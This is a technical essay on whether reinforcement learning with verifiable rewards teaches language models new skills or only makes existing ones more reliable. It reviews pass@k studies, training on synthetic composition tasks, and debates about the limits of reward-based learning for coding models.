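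Whether a composition of old steps counts as a new ability depends partly on how strictly one defines sharpening. A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability above zero, so under the strictest definition it could already produce anything, and training could never add an answer. The definition makes sense only with a limit on the number of attempts. With a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, a model has an even chance of solving the 50-step task within about 134 attempts, so someone with good tests could get the answer without further training. With a chance of one in 10²³, no computer could make enough attempts.

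It seems fair to call success at the longer task a new ability, even though the model could already do every step. Similarly, we would say that a pianist who can play each bar of a sonata nine times out of ten can't yet play the sonata. But this argument doesn't apply to a step that the model almost never gets right, perhaps because it lacks the concept.

### What people can write, judge and test

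In the dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, Demski first suggested that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at about human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that stopping there would make sense, because models depend heavily on data from people. Demski conceded the point and offered a better argument, that each kind of training has a different ceiling.

The ceiling for pretraining is at best what people can produce in large quantities. Training on human preferences raises it to what people can recognise as better, which is usually more than they can write themselves. In practice the ceiling is lower, because raters work fast and the model trained to predict their ratings makes mistakes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises it again, to what a computer can test. For example, tests and a clock can check whether a new sorting program is correct and runs in half the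 time, even if the people training the model could not have written it or cannot follow how it works.

People still write most of the tests, which limits what the third ceiling means for programming. A test suite rewards only the properties its author thought to check. Speed is easy to measure, but no one writes a test for a security hole they haven't imagined. Demski relies on some transfer here, expecting habits of reasoning that work on checkable tasks to help with others.

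A participant in an earlier debate had suggested that language models offer a way to reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from things people already know. Demski thinks a model that reached it would surpass all human experts at answering questions within their fields. He adds an "inductive closure", which also includes general patterns that someone could infer from existing examples, and everything that follows from those patterns.

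Deductive closure is such a high ceiling that it hardly limits anything in mathematics. Every provable theorem follows from the axioms, and the best move in any Go position follows from the rules. The difficulty is finding these conclusions, which raises the problems of long tasks and missing rewards again. In software, the closure leaves out ordinary facts that an agent can learn only by asking or trying, such as what a customer wants, how an undocumented server behaves under load, or which of four flags an unfamiliar command needs.

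Benson-Tilsen thinks the missing part is the discovery process itself, so a system could master one task after another without becoming much more creative. An onlooker compared the debate to whack-a-mole, because Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming anyone named and still run into one nobody had thought of. Demski replied that AI researchers can keep trying after a failure, which is a good reason to expect the fixes eventually but a weak reason to expect them by a particular year.

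### Go without human games

The best-known example of reinforcement learning going past human skill is in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, began with random moves and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. A network that DeepMind trained on human games for comparison was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

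Self-play avoids the problem of missing rewards. Every game has a winner, and the program always faces an opponent about as good as itself because it plays against itself. When the players are equal, the result carries one bit of information, the most a win or loss can carry. By comparison, the result of attempting a task with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success carries about a hundredth of a bit on average. AlphaGo Zero also searched ahead before each move and trained its network to choose the moves the search ranked highest, so it could learn from every position as well as from the final result.

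Programming has no such built-in opponent, so developers must supply tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. A model also needs human code to get started, because random characters practically never produce a program that passes a test, whereas random moves in Go still produce a finished game with a winner. The rules of Go define winning completely, but a program can pass every test and still be useless to the person who asked for it. The consequences of a bad design may also take months to appear, far longer than a game of Go lasts.

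Programming is closer to Go than most work is, because a computer can run the code and report exactly what happened. The larger doubt is whether skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks. Toby Ord of Oxford University notes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that DeepMind's superhuman Go player couldn't have played noughts and crosses against a child. Training a DeepMind system on one Atari video game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. This is less of a worry for contest programming than for an engineer's job.

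### Learning that stops when training ends

Steven Byrnes argues that an imitator can't copy the way systems like AlphaGo Zero learn, which is by changing their weights throughout training. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the moves of a program that is learning the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of practice, and the developers then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may be able to play like the beginner or like the expert, but Byrnes argues that it can't imitate the learning that turned one into the other. The program improved by changing its own weights, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes with fixed weights, using only the record in its context. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could discover the program's learning algorithm and run it. For a real transformer, Byrnes thinks, the only practical way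 to find out what a million steps of learning lead to is to carry them out.

Byrnes presents this as a narrow point about imitation, not an argument that language models can never reach superintelligence. It applies to the finished model in use. He points out that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a leading expert. His point doesn't apply directly to RLVR, which does carry out learning steps and change the weights.

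One reply is that companies can retrain models on their agents' experience, as Kokotajlo suggests. Byrnes expects such retraining to fail in the long run, because the model would train on its own mistakes, become more confident in them and make more. That is a danger when nobody checks the output, but in reinforcement learning on programs, tests catch many mistakes before they can become training data. His objection is therefore strongest for the parts of programming that tests don't cover, such as judging whether a design will last.

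Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that a system should learn from the consequences of its own actions instead of from records of what people did. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for this view, since it did better without human games. But a programming model can't start from random moves as AlphaGo Zero did, so it needs pretraining on human code to achieve its first successes. This answers Sutton's objection to beginning with human text, but it doesn't show that a model should stay close to that text afterwards or stop learning once people start using it.

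The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees the way AI companies train their models as evidence that the models lack something. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he describes an industry that builds practice environments to teach AI models to use web browsers or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. He recalls a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel responds that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every such task in every laboratory.

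Patel considers two replies to his argument. The first is that teaching a skill once and copying it is more efficient than having every model learn it at work. He agrees for common tools such as browsers and command lines, but says most jobs also need a lot of knowledge specific to one company. The second is that the present method only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to learn properly. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades.

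A commenter on the essay answers that such a system would only have to speed up ordinary research. If better learning is 10 to 20 years away at today's pace, automated coding and help with experiments could shorten most of that to one to three years. The commenter adds that a group of AIs could learn faster than a person by pooling their experience, even if the group needed a thousand times as much data. Pooling could work for much of programming, where similar tasks come up all the time, but not for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand different wars. Patel's argument is also mainly about replacing nearly all office workers. A coding system could do without a general way of learning for much longer, although it would still need to learn the peculiarities of each codebase.

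### How little a reward can teach

A reward of 1 or 0 contains at most one bit of information, however long the rollout. Ord compares this with pretraining, where each token provides up to about 16 bits early on and about 3 once the model predicts well. Over a 10,000-token rollout, a reward provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. If the rollout is a million tokens long, as Ord thinks likely for tasks that take a person an hour or two, reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth of the information that pretraining does for the same amount of computing.

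Ord points out that these figures are only upper limits. Partial credit can carry more than one bit, and much of the information in internet text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) adds that the useful information in reinforcement learning is scarce but cleanly separate from the noise. A model that imitates worked solutions has to absorb many details irrelevant to getting the answer right.

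The shortage also matters less if the model already has the skills. Choosing one of a thousand known strategies takes about ten bits of information, while learning the contents of an unfamiliar manual takes many thousands. RLVR should therefore be good at selecting and combining skills and bad at teaching facts, which fits the composition argument quite well. Dividing a task into checkable blocks also eases the shortage, since ten blocks can yield ten results to learn from instead of one. Ord suspects that the gains will be narrow, with models improving a lot on what companies train them for and little on anything else.

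His other objection concerns where the gains come from. Reinforcement learning brings some benefit even when answers stay the same length, but in an early reasoning model that Ord examined, more of the gain came from the ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that a company must typically increase the computing used for reinforcement learning 10,000-fold to get the same gain as from a 100-fold increase in the computing a model uses to answer. Early increases were cheap because companies had started with so little, but in October 2025 Ord expected further ones to become impractical soon.

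That forecast depends on companies continuing to use similar methods, and they have good reason to look for better ones. The part played by longer reasoning also doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds no ability. A base model can't improve as much simply by writing 30 times as much, so training must have brought out or taught the skill of using the extra length. A company pays for training once and every copy of the model benefits, but it pays for longer reasoning on each task. This recurring cost makes it harder to meet Lifland and Jurkovic's definition of a superhuman coder, which includes a cost limit.

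## Comparing base models with their reinforcement-trained versions

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the base model should solve everything its trained version solves, given enough attempts. Researchers can check this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They give both models the same problems, let each make hundreds of attempts, and compare their scores as k grows. The trained model should keep its lead if it has gained new abilities, but lose it if it has only become more reliable.

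In the best-known comparison of this kind, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that the trained models led when given few attempts, but the base models usually solved more problems when given enough attempts.

### Mathematics and vision

The mathematics experiments used three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Other researchers had already trained a version of each by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The six test sets ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024. The models made 128 attempts at each problem on most sets, and 1,024 on the hardest.

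With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. The base models caught up after tens to hundreds of attempts, and then solved more. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The same pattern appeared on two tests of visual mathematics, using a model that could read images and was trained on geometry diagrams.

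Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on one attempt came in the first 150 steps, while the score at 256 attempts fell by less than one point. After that, the model gained little on one attempt and lost more at 256. But on MATH500, an easier test set, all six versions of the training algorithm that the researchers tried ended slightly above the base model's 96.2% at 256 attempts.

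Reinforcement learning can make a model fail at problems it could solve before. Suppose that 90 out of 100 problems can be solved only by method A and the other 10 only by method B. Each method always works on its own problems, and the base model picks one at random for each attempt. It solves about half the problems on the first attempt and nearly all of them within ten. Training favours A because more problems need it. If the trained model chooses A 99.9% of the time, it solves about 90% of the problems on its first attempt, but the base model solves more when both get four or more attempts at each problem.

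Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a general version of this. If each method is the only one that works on some of the problems, any training that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on at least one problem. This tradeoff disappears when one method is at least as good as the others on every problem, since the model can switch to it without doing worse on any of them. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't expand the range of problems a model can solve. But the proof assumes that the list of methods is fixed and that training changes only how often the model uses each, so it doesn't rule out training that adds a method to the list.

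Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, gave the opposite result. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and it scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. They conclude that distillation brings in new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning works with those the model already has. They seem right about distillation. The result shows that a small model can learn from text what it would not have found by trial and error. However, it doesn't show where R1's methods came from, because R1 itself learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on a far larger base model.

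### Code

Yue and colleagues compared two pairs of models on coding. The first pair was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that already followed instructions and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning on 12,000 programming exercises. They tested this pair on 279 recent contest-style problems from LiveCodeBench and on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The second pair was DeepCoder-14B, which they describe as the strongest public coding model trained with reinforcement learning, and the model it started from, which had learned from R1's answers. They tested this pair only on LiveCodeBench because of the computation required.

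As with mathematics, the trained models led at first, and the starting models caught up as the number of attempts increased. The researchers list which problems each 7-billion-parameter model solved in one stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. Both models solved 19 of these, the starting model alone solved four more, and the trained model alone solved one. Chance could easily explain the four-to-one split. The 19 shared problems are better evidence because they show that the trained model mostly solved problems the starting model could already solve.

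Both starting models had already been through imitation learning, so neither was strictly a base model. The coding results therefore show what reinforcement learning added after that stage, but they don't isolate what the models had learned from pretraining alone.

### Right answers reached by luck

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. A language model's guesses are better than random, since faulty reasoning often leads close to the right answer. A base model's high score at large k may therefore come partly from lucky guesses.

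In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) count an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They call the resulting score CoT-Pass@K. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by the DAPO method, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. There were too many mathematical solutions to check by hand, so another language model with 8 billion parameters checked each one several times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases themselves.

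On the ordinary score, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had also found. On the stricter score, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The 2025 result matters more because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. On two easier sets the difference was less clear, since the base model soon found correct solutions. On Minerva, training brought no improvement.

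They also prove that a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound working leads to the right answer, β the chance that unsound working does, and p the share of attempts with sound working. With large groups of rollouts, the average advantage of an attempt with sound working is

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so training makes sound working more common. The proof is entirely compatible with sharpening, though, because it describes a model that already reasons soundly some of the time and learns to do so more often. The AIME scores are the real evidence for something more.

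Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read through the correct answers to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had reached at least one answer by valid reasoning on 24 of 25 such school word problems and on five of six such problems from AIME 2024. The trained model did no better, with 23 of 25 and four of six. However, these checks used a smaller base model than the one Wen and colleagues tested, and they covered only six AIME problems. Wen and colleagues, in turn, judged the reasoning with a model that had learned from R1's reasoning, and it may reject valid reasoning from a base model that skips steps or writes untidily. Together, the two studies suggest that base models catch up on AIME partly, but not entirely, through luck.

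This objection is much weaker for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass dozens of hidden tests by accident. A success at the 500th attempt nearly always means that the model produced a working solution. In the tests by Yue and colleagues, the starting models caught up on LiveCodeBench, which shouldn't have happened if luck were the whole explanation.

The model in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) is a counterexample. Wen and colleagues report that its developers found it kept a lead over the starting model on LiveCodeBench's February–May 2025 problems, and improved pass@k on other tests up to 1,024 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 44.1% of those LiveCodeBench problems on a single attempt. The developers concluded that the starting model had probably been guessing on the mathematics. The two groups disagree about code even though luck matters little there, possibly because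 of how the models were trained. For the ICLR conference in 2026, Wen and colleagues extended their own claim to coding.

### Answers cut short, and differences due to chance

Two practical issues also affect all these comparisons. Researchers limit the length of an answer and count it as wrong if it gets cut off. And the curves at large k depend on a handful of hard problems, so they may cross by chance.

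Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that with a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model ran out of room in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, DeepScaleR. On the same 1,000 problems, the starting model never overtook the trained one at 8,000 tokens. It appeared to overtake at 16,000, though chance could explain the difference, and clearly did at 32,000. Short limits had been helping the trained model, so correcting for them supports Yue and colleagues.

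Yang's statistical test gives less support to Yue and colleagues' findings. The trained models Yang examined included four that Yue and colleagues had used as their main evidence. All four fell behind their base models somewhere between 25 and 74 attempts, but chance could explain the loss for three of them, and the fourth model's loss was only narrowly significant. Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any overlap with DeepScaleR's training set, and allowed 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model, but two with 7 billion parameters, including the smaller AceReason-Nemotron model, showed no statistically significant loss.

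To follow the curves further, Yang trained a small base model in several ways and let each version make up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest of 3,000 new problems. In four runs of reinforcement learning, the trained model had fallen behind the base model by about the 200th attempt and stayed behind. At 4,096 attempts, it had solved between 10 and 17 fewer problems. A version trained to imitate 1,405 worked solutions had solved 24 more than the base model. These results fit the contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation, but the losses from reinforcement learning were tiny compared with its gains. One run raised the single-attempt score by 23 percentage points, while its loss at 4,096 attempts was 17 problems in 3,000, or about half a point. The evidence that the base model overtook the trained one was firm in only one of the four runs.

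The token limit, which many papers mention only in passing, also affects comparisons on code. On 542 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, both 1.5-billion-parameter trained models did better than their starting model on one attempt and were not clearly worse at any number of attempts. When Yang cut the limit to 2,000, both did worse than the starting model at every number of attempts.

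### Longer training

NVIDIA's ProRL responds to the idea that reinforcement learning has already shown its limits. Its developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before the models had begun to explore properly, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of subjects. According to Wen and colleagues, they found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some losses in pass@k.

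The table from Yue and colleagues seems to contradict this, because more training made the model worse when it had 256 attempts at each problem. But their training set had only 2,000 problems, so 450 steps of 128 problems each went through it about 29 times. Repeating the same problems that often does little to preserve a wide range of methods. We therefore can't infer from their result what long training on varied problems would do.

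ProRL's finished model was one of the two small models that fell behind their starting models in Yang's test. On the 1,060 competition problems, it solved about 72% on one attempt, against 60% for its starting model. It fell behind somewhere between the 12th and 63rd attempts, and after 128 attempts it was 2.1 percentage points behind. This gap reflects 33 problems that only the starting model ever solved, partly offset by about 11 that only the trained model did.

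Two problems from AIME 2024 show how uneven the effect of training was. The starting model solved each of them in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On problems that it no longer solved, the trained model usually finished its reasoning normally but kept arriving at the same wrong answer. Training improved results on most hard problems. Of the problems that the starting model had solved just once, the trained model no longer solved 44%, but the typical success rate on the rest rose sevenfold.

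If ProRL's claim is that long training lets a model solve more problems in total, these results don't support it for competition mathematics. They are also evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes a model worse at hard problems in general, since Yang traces the whole deficit to about 3% of the problems. The test provides little evidence about ProRL's other subjects, where wider training might have helped more.

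### Problems the base model never solved

Given enough attempts, a base model can already solve most of the problems that reinforcement learning fixes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but that its trained version got right. When the base model answered with some randomness, it solved each of them within 64 attempts. A stricter test has to start with problems that the base model never solves, where ordinary reinforcement learning has no correct answers to reward.

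In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a training method around such problems. They first let the model make 256 attempts at each training problem to find out which ones it solved easily, rarely or never. Then they chose ten of the rarely solved problems and ten of the unsolved ones, had a teacher write worked solutions, and trained the model to imitate them. Next, they used ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of problems chosen to include enough that the model could sometimes solve. They repeated the procedure three times, measuring again at the start of each round.

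They tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, while the new method raised it by 9.8. Across the five models, there had been 538 cases in which a model failed a test problem on all 256 attempts. After the new training, the models solved 226 of them.

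A second batch of 256 attempts by the same base models would also have solved some of those, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. But luck alone can't explain the change, because it would also have moved many problems from solved to unsolved. The total number of unsolved cases fell from 538 to 350, which means only 38 problems moved that way.

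The cause of the gain is harder to identify. The teacher's solutions came from outside the model, so the gain doesn't show that the model discovered anything through reinforcement learning alone. There were only 20 solutions per round, which suggests that much of the gain came from practice, but 20 good examples can be enough to introduce a method. The comparison includes the base model and ordinary reinforcement learning but no version that learned only from the teacher, so it can't separate the teacher's effect from that of practice.

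Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models is the same 8-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues used to check AIME solutions, yet here it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt. It tends to reason at great length, so a tight limit on answer length may explain the score. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish within the limit. Excluding that model, though, the method still solved 187 of 377 cases that the models could not solve before.

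The result fits the earlier arithmetic about rewards quite well, since a little outside help can make a first success possible. This isn't specific to mathematics. A company could have its engineers solve a few of the programming tasks its model always fails, and let the model practise from those solutions. But that would combine imitation with reinforcement learning, as most commercial training already does.

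### A much larger coding model

The models in these comparisons are small by commercial standards. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning at a very different scale. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, started from Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already had extensive reinforcement learning for programming. Cognition tripled the number of its own practice environments and trained the model further. For each rollout the reward was

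R = S − λC

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the attempt and λ sets how heavily the cost counts. The model's score on FrontierCode 1.1, Cognition's own test of 100 programming tasks, rose from 44.2% to 50.0%. It also gained between four and six points on three other tests of coding and command-line work.

More reinforcement learning still helped a model that had already had a lot of it, which is good evidence that the method could still produce gains as of September 2026. The evidence also comes from training agents that run commands and respond to the results, which Yue and colleagues thought might overcome the limits they had found.

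We can't tell from a single-attempt score whether the model gained a new ability. Suppose its chance of success rose from 50% to 79% on 20 of the 100 tasks, and nothing else changed. The score would rise by 5.8 points through sharpening alone. It would rise by nearly the same amount if the model instead learned to do about six tasks it had never managed before. We can distinguish the two cases only with repeated attempts. In the first, the old model would already solve almost all of the 20 tasks at least once in eight attempts, so pass@8 would barely move. In the second, pass@8 would rise by about six points.

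Even that comparison could show only what Cognition's training added to earlier reinforcement learning, because Kimi K3 was not a base model. Measuring what the two rounds added together would require comparing Cognition's model with the original model as it was after pretraining.

### What many attempts can show

Pass@k is much better at showing that a base model can solve a problem than that it can't. One correct program in 1,000 attempts proves that the model can produce it, but if 256 attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 1%. Claims about thousands of attempts therefore need to be tested with that many. Yang tried to predict results at 4,096 attempts from the first 256 and often couldn't tell which model would be ahead, because a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts and one it solves once in 100,000 both usually look unsolved after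 256.

A rare success is also of little use without thorough tests to pick it out from the failures. Making a one-in-a-thousand success reliable is therefore a large practical gain, even if it counts as sharpening. It also cuts the cost per solved task, which matters for the superhuman coder milestone.

Training could still raise scores a lot by making models more reliable. After 450 training steps, the model that Yue and colleagues trained solved 28.3% of the test problems in one attempt, while its base model solved 69.1% when given 256 attempts at each. If the trained model could reliably solve every problem its base model had solved at least once, its score would more than double without any new abilities. Whether that would be enough for a superhuman programmer depends on what the base model can do at its best, which for the largest models is mostly unknown outside the companies that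 own them.

Size may also matter. In Yang's test, the 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind and the 7-billion-parameter ones didn't, although they also differed in their training. But in their slides for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Yue and colleagues report that the same pattern held for Magistral Medium, a model they describe as close to the frontier at the time. They limit their conclusion to the reinforcement learning then in use in the open-source community, and suggest that larger models, more varied practice, better exploration and the use of tools might change it. SWE-2 has nearly 90 times as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in their paper, and its training includes several of the things they list.

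## Training experiments on tasks built to be new

It is hard to show that a method learned during reinforcement learning is new, because the base model's training data may already have included it. Several groups of researchers have therefore invented tasks that no model can have been trained on before. They choose what to teach the model first, check what it still can't do, and then reward it for correct answers. They can also test it on harder problems than the ones used in training.

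### From single functions to chains

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 short functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as `func_16`. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two stages. In the first, they showed the model the code of one function at a time, asked for its output on a given string and kept the correct answers. They then removed the code from the prompts and trained the model to imitate those answers, so it had to recall what each function did from its name.

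In the second stage, Yuan and colleagues trained the model on pairs such as `func_2(func_16(x))`, again without showing it the code. They took the training pairs from one group of functions and the test combinations from a separate group, so memorising pairs did not help.

One test problem was `func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))`. The innermost function comes first:

- `func_2` removes the vowels, which gives `htk`.
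- `func_14` doubles every letter, which gives `hhttkk`.
- `func_10` alternates small and capital letters, which gives `hHtTkK`.

After the first stage, the model answered `hToEk`. It had alternated the case of the letters in the original string and ignored the other two functions. A version then rewarded for practising single functions answered `hTk`, which leaves out the doubling. The version rewarded on pairs got the right answer, although it had never practised a chain of three. It began by doubling every letter of the original string, then went back and removed the vowels first. The model already knew the individual functions, and its new ability is passing each result on to the next function in longer chains than it has practised.

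Another version in the comparison practised on pairs over several rounds, making many attempts and learning to imitate the correct ones.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, single functions only | under 25% | almost 0% |
| Imitation of its own correct answers, pairs | 15% | under 3% |
| Reward, pairs | 64% | 27% |

Greater accuracy on single functions can't explain this improvement. The version in the first row got about 90% of single functions right, so it should have solved about 81% of pairs (0.9²) if it had known how to chain them. Most of its errors on chains of three came from overlooking functions or misreading how they were nested. After training with rewards for pairs, the model no longer overlooked functions, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes within a single function.

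With one or two functions, the rewarded model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues. With five functions, the lead grew from four percentage points on one attempt to about 25 after a thousand. Practice with strings also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95, 14 and 18 to make 99. Accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from 17% to 35%, though the model had received no rewards for Countdown. A model that had not first learned the basics of Countdown did not improve at it after the practice with strings.

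This is good evidence that a reward can teach a model to combine skills, but the ability may not be new. Llama had surely read many nested function calls in ordinary code. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 answers that each dealt with a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. If so, the reward partly restored earlier behavior. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems, and a chain of three functions requires both.

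The result is also weak evidence about imitation in general, because the model imitated only itself and saw no expert demonstrations. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) trained models with up to 32 billion parameters to write programs out of small operations, and found that imitation did teach them to combine the operations. A handful of examples was enough if no shortcut led to the same result, but the models learned nothing from ten times as many examples with shortcuts. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but didn't extend it to longer combinations. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, possibly because writing a suitable program takes more searching than tracing a given one.

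Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, offer an explanation for the failure of self-imitation. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew all of its pretraining data and could check every step it wrote. When they used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers, the model first became more reliable at single replacements. It then began to merge several replacements into one valid step and reuse these merged steps on other problems. A model trained to imitate its own correct answers improved early and then levelled off because it produced many invalid shortcuts.

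They found something similar in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model reached valid compressed solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training.

### When better steps are enough

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that practice on single operations can be enough for models to solve problems that combine several. They invented four small systems of calculation, based on coded steps along a line, the rotors of an Enigma machine, knitting instructions and a Rubik's cube. In the Enigma system, for example, combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B, because B moves a letter forward one place, C moves it two, and A follows Z. Six models with up to 12 billion parameters practised problems with one operation, and the researchers tested them on problems with two to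 five.

Before training, a model had failed some of the test problems on all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of those problems at least an eighth of the time, and its average success rate on this group was about 60%. Luck can't explain such a change, since even an eighth would mean 16 successes in 128 attempts where there had been none. Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps predicted success on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

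Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, and for practical purposes it is one. But some of the problems they class as impossible were probably just very hard for the untrained model. In the paper's example, a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, so it has about a 73% chance of failing the whole problem 128 times in a row.

The training that produced these gains also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some steps they had already mastered, while the Qwen models lost little.

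Practice on single steps most likely worked here because the models could already work through a calculation one operation at a time and lacked only accuracy. It failed for Yuan and colleagues, whose model did not already tend to chain steps together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on whole multi-step tasks, because in its experiments practice on combinations also improved the separate skills, while practice on separate skills taught combinations less reliably. This matters for programming because it is much easier to collect exercises on single functions than to build realistic projects.

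### A language no model had read

*RL Grokking Recipe* looked for programming tasks on which a model failed every time. It took Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each robot carries, and turned the game's machines into a small programming language. The paper also introduced its own puzzles. In one family, a program must accept a robot if its tape contains a particular sequence of colours, such as BRRR (blue, red, red, red). A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the problems in this family, even with 128 attempts at each.

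One failed program read the tape from the front and rejected the robot at the first colour that didn't fit. It would reject BBRRR, although the last four colours are the right ones, yet the model wrote in its explanation that the program would accept that tape. A correct program has to treat the second B as a possible new start and then check for the first R. After training, the model wrote a program that did this and also went back to the right point after every other mismatch.

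The model made no progress when only fully correct programs earned a reward, so the researchers began with partial credit. After about 100 steps of training, the share of fully correct programs was still under 1%, and more partial credit didn't raise it. The researchers then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. The share stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a jump after a long plateau "grokking".

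This result is hard to describe as only making existing answers more likely, at least within a practical number of attempts. But the underlying idea was not new. The failed answer was already based on a finite-state machine, a standard textbook device that tracks how much of a pattern has matched so far. The model learned to make that idea work in an unfamiliar language, which we count as learning when human programmers do it.

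The method also failed on a harder family of tasks, where the program had to put a given run of colours at the front of the tape. The machines can only remove colours from the front and add them at the end, so the program has to move the whole tape around. Partial credit rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a program that passed every test.

### Getting the first success, and where the help comes from

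Partial credit was one way to get the model started. Training it first on easier puzzles also worked, but only with some kinds of puzzle. The researchers tried two kinds, of about equal difficulty, to prepare the model for finding a run of colours. The model learned to solve almost all of the run-finding problems after training on pattern-matching puzzles, but its scores stayed low after training on puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes this to how similar the tasks were, which a developer may not be able to judge in advance.

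A third kind of help is to show the model solved examples and gradually take them away. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Q, a terse language used for financial databases and rare in public code. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on Q code but solved none of the test problems. At the start of training, half the prompts began with two working programs on similar topics. This share fell steadily to zero by the end of training, and the final test included no examples.

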